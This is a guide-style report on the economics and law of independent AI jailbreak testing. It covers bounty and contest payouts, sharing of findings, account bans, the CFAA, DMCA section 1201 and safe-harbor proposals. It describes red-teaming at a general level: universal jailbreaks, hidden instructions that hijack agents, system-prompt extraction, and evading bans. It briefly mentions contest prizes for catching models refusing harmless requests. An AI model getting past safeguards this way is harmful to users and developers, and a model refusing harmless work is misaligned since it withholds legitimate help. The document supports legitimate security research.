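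This suggests that published jailbreaks have so far given ordinary cybercriminals little help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with jailbroken models, although those who succeed may have no reason to say so on a forum. The study also leaves out governments and organised crime, and it is about hacking and fraud, where a failed attempt has minor consequences and the harm from any one success is usually limited. It doesn't settle whether a tester should post a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to produce a pathogen, because such misuse may be extremely rare and still do more harm than everything recorded on the forums.

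Skilled attackers do make good use of other public security material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that publicly available frameworks for running automated attacks help explain why state services and lone individuals now work in similar ways. It also describes an extortionist who appeared to collect bug bounty submissions to learn about particular targets. Anthropic is reporting on misuse of its own product, and these cases involve software tools and bug reports, not shared jailbreak prompts. Still, they give a group good reason to protect its archive of findings, because an intruder who copied it would get years of work at once.

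McCarthy, who runs a server for jailbreakers, admits he is unsure whether it could help someone do something awful. His uncertainty is reasonable, because a prompt can be shared several times before anyone misuses it. Findings involving CBRN weapons and universal jailbreaks that still work are the most important to keep off an open server. For other findings, the owner can ask members to demonstrate jailbreaks on requests that are forbidden but harmless.

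### Secrets that pay and prompts that don't

Payment gives testers a reason to keep techniques to themselves. A developer has little reason to pay for a jailbreak its staff can read on GitHub, so a technique loses most of its bounty value once it is public. In a prize competition, a contestant who explains a working attack before it ends helps rivals compete for the same money. The same conflict can arise within a group if each member submits findings alone and keeps the reward. Members will share more freely if the group submits findings jointly and divides the money by a rule agreed in advance.

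Money discourages sharing most when a technique is valuable. Someone like Bettridge, who earns a few dollars a challenge on the Arena, would lose little by sharing a minor trick, but Anthropic's challenge to break its classifiers offered $30,000, according to Latent Space. Universal jailbreaks are worth the most to developers and are also the most dangerous to post, so keeping them secret may well protect the public. But learners and other developers then see less of the best work, even when the same weakness affects those developers' models.

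Pliny sat out that $30,000 challenge, which few testers can afford to do, and demanded that Anthropic make the resulting data open. Pliny also complained about software faults, judging errors and rule changes, so openness may not have been the only reason.

When testers publish jailbreaks, developers can collect them for free and train a model or a classifier to resist them, much as security start-ups copy messages from BASI. Latent Space reports that a fragment from Pliny's published prompts is so deeply embedded in models that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. If so, at least one developer has trained a model on text containing the fragment, though probably by collecting web pages in bulk rather than in a deliberate effort to improve safeguards.

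X's new terms make the exchange especially one-sided. According to PiunikaWeb, the terms count users' AI prompts and the answers as content that X may use to train Grok, xAI's model. A tester who jailbreaks Grok on X could therefore lose their account for the attempt while xAI keeps the prompt as training data.

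## Choosing how to be paid: bounties, prize competitions, contracts and grants

Independent testers earn money in four main ways. A bounty pays for a finding, a prize competition for outperforming other contestants, a contract for time and a grant for a project. A group that depends on the money should first consider who bears the cost when testers find nothing. Testers bear it in a bounty or competition, where they may work for weeks without earning anything, while whoever commissioned the work bears it under a contract or grant.

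| Route | Who may enter | What earns money | Top and typical reward | Who carries the risk of finding nothing | What behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private jailbreak bounty | Applicants the developer accepts | A universal jailbreak that draws out dangerous biology | Top: $50,000 at OpenAI, $35,000 at Anthropic. Typical: unknown | Tester | A long, secret search for one severe flaw |
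| Public bug bounty | Almost anyone | A flaw that harms users or the company, usually excluding jailbreaks | Top: $172,000 at OpenAI, with bonuses. Typical: a few hundred dollars | Tester | Well-documented reports that fit the developer's list |
| Prize competition | On Gray Swan's Arena, adults outside five barred countries | Breaking set targets | Pool: $300,000 in October 2026. Average per entrant: about $86 in 2025 | Tester | Speed and breadth |
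| Contract | Testers the client chooses | Time and a report | Negotiated. A firm's two-week mock cyber attack: about $30,000 | Client | Thorough coverage, and pleasing the client |
| Grant | Applicants with a convincing proposal | A research project | From free use of a model to millions of dollars | Funder | Slower work, including studies that find no flaw |

### What developers pay bounties for

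OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties mainly cover biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into a standing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The higher reward applied immediately to GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, but testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in the programme. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted.

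OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) originally offered the $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without setting off moderation. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success but promised nothing to whoever came second. A year earlier, its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had required ten answers and offered a further $10,000 to the first team that got them using several prompts. OpenAI did not say in its July announcement whether only the first success earns the $50,000, so applicants should ask.

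Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers, so two testers who find different ones can both earn money. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and free use of a model protected by its latest classifiers. It grades the answers they obtain for detail and accuracy, and pays on a sliding scale at its sole discretion.

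Public bounties mostly exclude jailbreaks. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. It pays, for example, for hidden text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade an account ban. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, put the top reward at $7,500.

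OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT could earn up to $30,000. An exceptional one could earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, which favour high-quality reports and regular contributors. OpenAI also raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, more than quadrupling them on average. Someone whose only skill is writing prompts will rarely be able to earn these rewards.

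According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google similarly excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues from its AI bounty, although it encourages people to report them. It pays for certain kinds of damage that an attack can cause. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a top reward of $20,000 for making a flagship product take a harmful action, $15,000 for stealing sensitive data and up to $5,000 for smaller problems. Bonuses can bring the maximum to $30,000, which TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* confirms.

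Most of what hobbyists produce therefore has no regular buyer. None of these bounties covers a narrow jailbreak that gets a chatbot to break an ordinary rule, probably because developers would receive more reports than they could grade. One partial exception is hacking, where Anthropic has opened a channel for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies.

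### Checking a complaint about OpenAI's safety bounty

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised OpenAI's public safety bounty for its low payouts. Its author counted six rewarded reports since July 2025, with a recent average payout of $250, the programme's minimum.

The starting date is doubtful because OpenAI announced the public programme on 25 March 2026, though a private trial may have begun earlier. Six rewards in about three months would be less striking than six in nearly a year. The low figures are plausible, because Quinn reported two rewards averaging $500 within days of the launch. If both counts are right and the four later reports each earned the minimum, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total.

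OpenAI's security bounty has been much busier than the safety bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* counted 409 rewarded flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or nearly 12 a month. The safety bounty has averaged about two a month since its public launch.

OpenAI has paid few rewards, and the critic thinks the most likely explanation is that its systems are already fairly robust. The critic also suggests that few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may define flaws narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they can't see the reports OpenAI rejected or its reasons. The critic wants developers to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, leaving out dangerous details. This would take OpenAI little effort and would let testers judge whether the programme was worth their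 time.

### How Gray Swan makes a business of contests

Competitions do pay for narrow attacks. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest for which the UK's AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put up $171,800. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* explains how the company divided the money:

- $86,000 went to the contestants who broke the most targets.
- $45,000 was for sharing out equally among successful attacks. In Gray Swan's own example, 3,000 successes sharing $15,000 would earn $5 each.
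- $25,800 was for bonuses of $300 to the first person to break every target in a round on a given model.
- $10,000 rewarded people who caught models refusing harmless requests.
- $5,000 went on $100 prizes for newcomers.

Contestants got no extra points for breaking the same target on the same model twice, and speed settled ties. These rules rewarded trying a working attack on as many targets as possible and then moving on. Anyone who spent a week studying why one attack worked would have fallen behind. Gray Swan did not immediately pay out earnings below $100 but carried them over to later contests.

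Gray Swan requires contestants to be at least 18 and bars entries from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. In 2025 it also banned automated tools. By October 2026 its rules had changed to require a person to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan excludes anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent, as Kahn reported. That month's contest, on hidden instructions, offered $300,000, the company's largest prize pool so far. It added scenarios weekly until 2 November.

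Gray Swan profits from the contests in several ways. On its sales page, *Test Safety at Scale*, it offers developers unpublished attacks and findings to cite in their system cards, the documents in which they describe how they tested a model. The company claims on that page to have more than 23,000 testers, while Kahn reported about 15,000. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), which announced the company's new investment, said that it had over 20 customers and that the Arena had produced more than a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train Shade, its attacking agent, and Cygnal, its filter.

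This may surprise contestants from 2025, whose contest page included the statement "Gray Swan doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". The company may have changed its policy since, or kept that contest's attacks out of the training data. Contestants have reason to check which rule applies, because an attack that earned $5 in prizes may keep improving products that Gray Swan sells to businesses.

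The public contests also help Gray Swan to recruit. By June 2025, it had paid testers over $370,000 and hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from among them (Gray Swan, 2025). The ten contestants with the most successes in the AISI contest were eligible for fast-tracked interviews at the company or at AISI. Contests let Gray Swan watch people work for a long time before it invites them to test unreleased models in private. There are very few such positions for the thousands of people who have joined the Arena.

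Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, blames the shrinking pool of able and willing testers on the technical skill needed to attack agents. He told Kahn that models have also become more robust, and that an attacker may have to reach an agent indirectly, for example by planting text on a scam website or posting images to a forum.

Pay may be part of the problem too. Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, had 631 participants and $40,000 in prizes, or about $63 each. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that nearly 2,000 people entered the AISI contest, which works out at about $86 each in prize money. The average rose by about a third, which may not have made up for the extra work. Other companies also want these testers. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) offered $100,000 in prizes for an online game about manipulating agents, advertised as open to anyone who can type.

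### What a bounty is worth before anyone wins it

A headline reward is what the winner gets. Someone deciding whether to enter needs to know the expected pay, which is the average across all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. The numbers of rivals and chances of success in the following example are invented.

Suppose that n equally good testers enter a bounty, that each has a chance q of finding a universal jailbreak before it closes, and that only the first to succeed receives the reward, B. One tester fails with a chance of 1 − q. If their results are independent, all of them fail with a chance of (1 − q)^n, so the developer pays with a chance of 1 − (1 − q)^n. The testers are equally good, so each can expect an equal share:

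Expected pay = B × (1 − (1 − q)^n) / n

With 20 testers, a 10% chance each and a reward of $25,000, the developer has about an 88% chance of having to pay. Each tester can expect about $1,100. Doubling the reward to $50,000 doubles this to about $2,200, if the larger reward doesn't attract more rivals. The effect of the other two numbers is less obvious, as these results for a $25,000 reward show:

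| Number of testers | 1% chance each | 10% chance each | 50% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $245 | $2,050 | $4,840 |
| 20 | $228 | $1,100 | $1,250 |
| 100 | $158 | $250 | $250 |

Rivals matter little when success is very unlikely, because they will probably fail too. If the jailbreak is easy, somebody is almost certain to find it, so each tester's expected pay is close to the reward divided by the number of testers. Testers therefore gain little when they all become more skilled. If all 20 raise their chance of success from 10% to 20%, each one's expected pay rises only from $1,100 to about $1,240. If only one does, that tester's expected pay doubles to $2,200. This gives testers a reason to keep their best methods secret, even from friends who have entered the same bounty.

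Fortune (2026) put the traditional price of a two-week mock cyber attack on a company at about $30,000, or $3,000 per working day. The firm's fee covers overheads and perhaps several people, so it is not a tester's wage. By contrast, if each of the 20 testers in the example spends ten working days on the bounty, they earn an average of $110 a day. To raise that average to a modest $500, the developer would have to offer about $114,000.

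The bounty looks cheap to the developer, which can expect to pay about $22,000 for 200 days of searching. The same money would buy seven days from the firm. Many of the 200 days would be wasted because testers who can't talk to one another will try the same things, but the testers bear nearly all of that loss.

A rule that pays only the first person to succeed can also matter more than the size of the reward. Suppose Anthropic paid its full $35,000 to everyone who found a jailbreak, and all the jailbreaks were different. A tester with a 10% chance of success could then expect $3,500 on average, compared with about $2,200 from a $50,000 reward that only one of 20 testers with the same chance can win. Anthropic may pay less than its maximum and can reject a jailbreak as too similar to another, so the real gap is probably smaller, and the $50,000 reward could even have the higher expected payout.

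The search may also cost money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A tester who spent that much would need at least a 28% chance of winning a $50,000 reward to break even, or a 40% chance of winning $35,000. Each tester in the example has about a 4% chance. The estimate depends on which attacks FAR.AI ran, and a talented person might need only time and a free account. Even so, it suggests why a bounty of this size may attract enthusiasts more readily than businesses.

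Real testers vary in skill, and the best can expect to earn much more than the average. Sharing rewards doesn't change the average member's expected earnings, but it can make their income steadier. If five of the 20 agree to share any reward, their joint chance of winning is about 22%, and each still expects $1,100. They can also raise their chances by dividing up the search so that they don't repeat one another's failures. They should first check that the developer's secrecy rules let participants talk to one another.

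### A few large rewards and a lot of unpaid work

HackerOne counted 22 hackers who had each earned over $1 million in software bounties through its platform, according to Rethink Priorities' 2023 study *AI Safety Bounties*. Google paid nearly $12 million to 660 security researchers in 2024, according to Expert Insights, an average of about $18,000 each. That average covers only people Google paid, so it leaves out those who looked for flaws and found none.

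Most rewards are small. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reports that testers found 14 flaws within a day of OpenAI opening its security bounty in 2023. Most of these flaws paid $200 to $300, and one paid $6,500. Three years later, Quinn put the average reward at about $591, when the maximum was $100,000. OpenAI's increase in November 2026 should raise the average, but probably not enough for many people to live on it.

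Contests make the unpaid work easier to see. Croft counted 1.8 million attempts in the AISI contest, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Contestants made around 900 attempts each on average, and the sponsors paid less than ten cents per attempt. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes, or one for every 75 entries. Each prize was $500 in credit for using OpenAI's models, not cash.

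Developers may get less from all this work than the totals suggest. A researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries in the feedback contest had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and attributed this mainly to the company's contest design. Failed attempts still show which attacks a model resists, and on the Arena they may become training data.

Many contestants enjoy the puzzles and would do them without pay, and some, like Bettridge, have well-paid jobs. Someone without a salary is less able to afford a month on a search that will probably earn nothing. Bounties and contests favour people with money or spare time, regardless of talent. A group that wants a wider range of testers will need another source of income to pay them.

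Based on the study, sponsors of software bounties can expect roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. At that rate, the AISI contest would have attracted about 3,400 people, well above the nearly 2,000 who took part. Fewer people may be interested in attacking AI agents than in looking for software bugs.

### Contracts and grants

A contract gives testers a predictable income and the client some control over what they examine. A bounty hunter has no reason to check a safeguard that looks solid, because confirming that it works pays nothing. Under a contract, the client can pay a team to check every safeguard on a list. Contracts suit groups that have salaries to pay and developers that need to know before a release whether any obvious flaws remain.

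The weakness of contracts is that the client decides whether to hire the group again, so the group may fear losing the next job if it finds something embarrassing. A bounty hunter earns more for such a finding. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that avoiding bad incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties over other kinds of testing. His view carries some weight because FAR.AI tests models for developers before release. But a developer also writes the rules of its bounty and judges the entries, so bounties don't remove the problem altogether.

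Grants pay for work that has no immediate buyer, such as comparing several developers' models or studying why a kind of attack works. They can also fund work that finds a safeguard held, which would earn nothing in a bounty. However, applicants risk writing a proposal that isn't funded. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reported that its Cybersecurity Grant Program had received over a thousand applications in two years and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3%. OpenAI also introduced small grants in the form of credit for using its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. These credits help with the cost of testing but don't provide an income.

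Philanthropic money is safer for a group that wants to criticise developers. FAR.AI, a non-profit, has secured $30 million in philanthropic commitments, but it has research staff and a track record that a new group of jailbreakers won't have. A new group could begin with contests, use the results to support an application for a small grant, and take contracts later if it wants to employ people.

A funder could also pay bounties directly. Rethink Priorities considered this the most promising design. An independent body would define dangerous behaviour in advance and pay up to $1 million to anyone who got a public model to show it. Rethink Priorities estimated that a trial would cost up to $500,000. The developer would have no say in whether a finding counted. But the organisers would need legal advice because they would be paying people to attack another company's product, and a high prize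 might encourage people to produce material that is too dangerous to circulate.

### Fame and brokers

A developer's money also competes with publicity. Someone who breaks a new model on release day can post about it at once and may win followers, speaking invitations and clients. Testers in a private bounty give this up, usually for a small chance of a large reward. For an unknown tester, the publicity may well be worth more than the $1,100 in the example.

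Rethink Priorities saw a downside for the public in this exchange. People who would have explored a model anyway, and published a striking example of its dangers, may keep quiet because they hope to be paid. Most people would want silence about instructions for a biological weapon, but if the flaw is less dangerous, silence may spare the developer embarrassment while the public loses a useful warning. The study recommends that organisers announce in advance what will become public.

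Brokers, who buy security flaws and resell them, are another possible source of money. CyberExperts' *OpenAI's Six-Figure Bug Bounty* suggests that higher rewards may help OpenAI outcompete them. The article is about conventional security flaws, which can stay secret and useful for a long time, so it is weak evidence that brokers also buy jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a commercial model would be a poor purchase for a broker, since cybercriminals complain that theirs usually stop working within a week. A jailbreak of an open model would last longer, but no developer's bounty described here pays for those.

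## Getting permission to test: terms of service, account bans and the law

A bounty or contract gives a tester permission to test within stated limits. Most jailbreaking happens without that permission, and even well-meaning testers can then break three kinds of rule that people often confuse. Anyone who uses a commercial model accepts the developer's terms of service, which are a contract, and breaking them can get their account banned. Computer-misuse law forbids getting into computers without authorisation, and breaking it can lead to prosecution. Copyright law forbids breaking the digital locks on protected works, such as the encryption on a film. A jailbreak nearly always breaks the terms of service, but it is much less clear that it breaks either law.

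### What a developer can do under its terms

Developers publish usage policies that list what people may not do with a model, and breaching a policy also breaches the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that had exposed weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. The terms apply whether someone wants to expose a flaw or exploit it. A developer may close a violator's account or sue. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that trying to get harmful answers still violated developers' usage policies.

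Testers are more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney, which suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspensions were fair. In one public case, Midjourney banned Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, while he was investigating whether its system plagiarised existing images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those as well and kept his subscription fees.

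Bans can also affect which models researchers test. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a jailbreak study that left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiments, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. Testers who download an open model and run it on their own computer can't be suspended, which, according to Longpre and colleagues, helped make Meta's open Llama models popular with researchers. But the models that most need outside testing may well be the commercial ones that millions of people use, and testers can be banned from those.

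In April 2025, OpenAI closed the account of Pliny, by then one of the best-known jailbreakers, and later restored it. Pliny could complain to a large audience. A student with the same findings but no followers would have had less reason to expect the account back. Restoring an account also does not give its holder permission to run further tests.

Personal contacts can also help testers get access and attention. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew at developers to get attention for their findings. Protection based on personal contacts depends on staff who may change jobs, and it gives testers a reason not to annoy them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre said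 that researchers also feared spoiling their chances of a job at the companies.

### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It allows both prosecutions and civil lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they merely use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The ruling probably helps a jailbreaker who logs in normally and types an unusual request. It may not help a tester who tricks an AI agent into opening a stranger's files, because the tester never had permission to access them.

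In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, people must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make systems safer. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* that this had long been the department's informal position.

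Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy doesn't stop a developer from suing AI testers or a state from applying its own computer-crime law to them. The Justice Department can also change the policy without asking Congress. And the policy protects research into security, whereas many AI tests look for bias, abuse or false information. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that existing protections may not cover such work.

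A tester can also lose the policy's protection by handling a finding badly. Foley & Lardner's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* notes that looking for flaws to extort a system's owner does not count as good faith. A group that asks a developer for money while hinting that it may publish takes a serious risk, even if it thinks of the money as a bounty.

Testers have some reason to fear that a developer would call unwelcome testing a crime. According to Longpre and colleagues, when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large claim, not pursuing a jailbreaker, but the episode shows how a company in a dispute might describe unusual prompts.

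### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The software behind a chatbot is probably copyrighted, at least in part. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked for a broader one that would also cover research on harmful outputs.

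The Register recommended refusing it, mainly because she thought that section 1201 probably didn't apply to what the researchers did. The U.S. Copyright Office considered three barriers that they might face:

- A login is a genuine access control, and breaking into someone's account could violate section 1201. But a banned researcher who opens a new account is using a valid password, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even if the user had no permission.
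- A rate limit restricts how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher who slows down to stay under it is complying with it. Sending requests from changing internet addresses didn't seem to be circumvention either, although the evidence on this was thin.
- Safeguards don't lock the model, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through them. A jailbreak may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but the system processes it like any other prompt.

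The decision therefore helped testers somewhat, even though it refused the exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose authors had worked on the campaign for an exemption, called it a partial win because a tester threatened under section 1201 could cite the Register's reasoning. But a court could disagree with her, and her findings concerned only the evidence before her. She also wrote that this was "not an approval of this conduct". In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official likewise said that the Office was not judging the policy behind the research. Breaking encryption to study a model for reasons other than security probably remains illegal.

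The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, accepted most of the Register's analysis. However, it thought that section 1201 did apply when someone used a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer has trained it not to reveal. Extracting system prompts is popular among jailbreakers, and BASI began as a game of doing so. The Register's view is more favourable to them, but a group that publishes or sells what it extracts would be unwise to treat the question as settled, because wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

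The U.S. Copyright Office has since started its next round. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office issued its proposals on 28 October 2026 and sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Any exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Examples of projects dropped for fear of section 1201 would help testers who want an exemption, because the Register found no specific case in 2024.

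### Illegal outputs, and the law outside the United States

Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some countries even during red teaming, particularly with image and video generators. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. A developer's promise not to sue over such a test doesn't rule out criminal prosecution.

American policies don't bind foreign prosecutors. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and Parliament passed it without a specific defence for good-faith research. The NCSC and AISI have welcomed bounties for jailbreaks, but their approval doesn't authorise anyone to test a particular company's model. EU countries have their own computer-crime laws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published recommendations on coordinated disclosure in 2022, but these only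 advise governments and give researchers no immunity. Clear permission from the system's owner therefore protects a tester in the UK or the EU better than a general claim of good faith.

### The proposal for two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that developers protect outside testers in two ways. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a developer would promise not to sue people who follow its rules. It would treat their research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claims under the DMCA and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the testing. If somebody else sued a tester, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

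A legal promise doesn't keep an account open, because the staff who suspend accounts may not know about it and the software may not allow for it. The second proposal, a technical safe harbor, would commit the developer to making reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers and to restoring accounts suspended by mistake. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access, but it would be responsible for any misuse. Or the developer could let researchers appeal suspensions through a transparent process. Appeals would suit hobbyists and pseudonymous groups better, since few have a university to vouch for them.

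In return, testers could test only the systems the developer had listed, and would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. A tester who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it at once and delete all copies.

The case for these protections rests partly on chilling effects, meaning useful research that people avoid or delay out of fear. Drawing on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, Longpre et al. described researchers who waited for others to go first, chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important, or shared findings only with close contacts. The group wanted safe harbors, which may have biased their account. But they also noted that their sample left out anyone too frightened to start, so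 the problem could be larger than it looked.

The Copyright Office was sceptical that section 1201 had deterred research. It listed several studies that had tested commercial models without apparent trouble, including the *Do Anything Now* study of shared jailbreaks. However, it was considering only the effect of section 1201, and it accepted that bans and rate limits could hinder research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) adds that many of the published studies come from laboratories with direct connections to the companies. Published studies can't show how many people without such connections decided against doing one.

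### Could a safe harbor protect criminals?

If a developer catches a criminal extracting instructions for a weapon, the criminal could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbor protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. Someone who sold or used the instructions would have broken those rules and could still be sued or prosecuted. Klyman and colleagues argue that hostile governments will find flaws in AI models anyway, and that a ban on testing mainly keeps the public from learning about them.

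These replies work well for lawsuits, because a court can look at what the person did, but less well for account bans. A developer that sees dangerous requests has to decide quickly whether to block them, often without knowing who is asking. If it waits and the user turns out to be hostile, a later lawsuit won't take the information back. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they say that safety testing brings no additional safety risks, because a successful test creates harmful material that the tester can lose or leak.

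The Register said she would have had significant reservations about an exemption for research on other companies' servers without their permission. Large models are expensive to run, and heavy unauthorised use might make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap access.

Testers who accept more conditions should get more protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing that apply only if auditors follow established best practices. It also seeks to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody is answerable when something goes wrong. A developer might, for example, let anyone test for rude or biased answers but require people to identify themselves before trying to get biological weapons information. A pseudonymous collective could still qualify if an officer or lawyer vouched for its members.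 An open Discord server probably couldn't, because nobody controls what its members do with the answers.

### What developers have adopted

OpenAI was the first developer to respond to the 2024 paper. After seeing an early draft, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought its boundaries remained unclear. OpenAI still closed Pliny's account a year later, but Pliny's testing may not have met the safe harbor's conditions.

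Other developers were slower. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. By June, several companies had told Klyman and colleagues that they would change nothing until a government made them. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

On 20 January, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive restrictive terms to a limited extent and support researchers against claims by third parties. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on earlier protections, including the Justice Department's policy.

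HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers and researchers, favours testers in some details. It says that neither side should decide alone what counts as good faith, and that a customer can't withdraw protection retroactively. The safe harbor covers attempts to bypass safeguards, but it doesn't widen a programme's scope and applies only to systems that the customer owns or controls. The commitments HackerOne describes cover lawsuits and terms of service but don't include a promise to keep accounts open, so they are closer to the legal safe harbor than to the technical one.

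HackerOne sells testing services, so it benefits when more companies invite testers. It named no adopters of its AI safe harbor in the announcement. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but customers have to switch the safe harbor on, so testers can check for the badge on the programme's page. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still thought that safe harbors might not clearly protect people who report jailbreaks, because many security programmes explicitly exclude jailbreaks. One of the clearest exceptions is an Anthropic channel that covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing an NDA.

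### Checks before the first prompt

A group can settle most of these points in an afternoon. It should keep a dated copy of every policy it relies on, because developers change their policies. A lawyer should review anything that involves dangerous material or other people's data.

- Scope: List the exact models, products and kinds of attack that the developer allows. A business may have built its chatbot on somebody else's model, so permission from the model's developer may not cover the business's own system.
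- Accounts: Ask for a research account, and find out whether the developer allows automated tools and how to appeal against a suspension. Don't use an account that the group needs for other work. Opening a new account after a ban is probably not circumvention under American copyright law, but it may well break the contract again.
- Prohibited outputs: Decide in advance what nobody will try to produce, starting with anything that is illegal to create or possess. Where possible, use a harmless request that the same safeguard blocks.
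- Data handling: Use invented records and accounts that belong to the group when testing agents. Decide who may see harmful answers, where to store them and when to delete them. If real people's data appears, stop and report it.
- Written authorisation: Get permission from someone with the power to give it, covering the systems, methods, dates and people involved. A friendly message from an employee is better than nothing, but it may not bind the company. Testers who use pseudonyms should make sure that they can later prove the permission was theirs.

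## Agreeing terms with a developer: secrecy, data, access and independence

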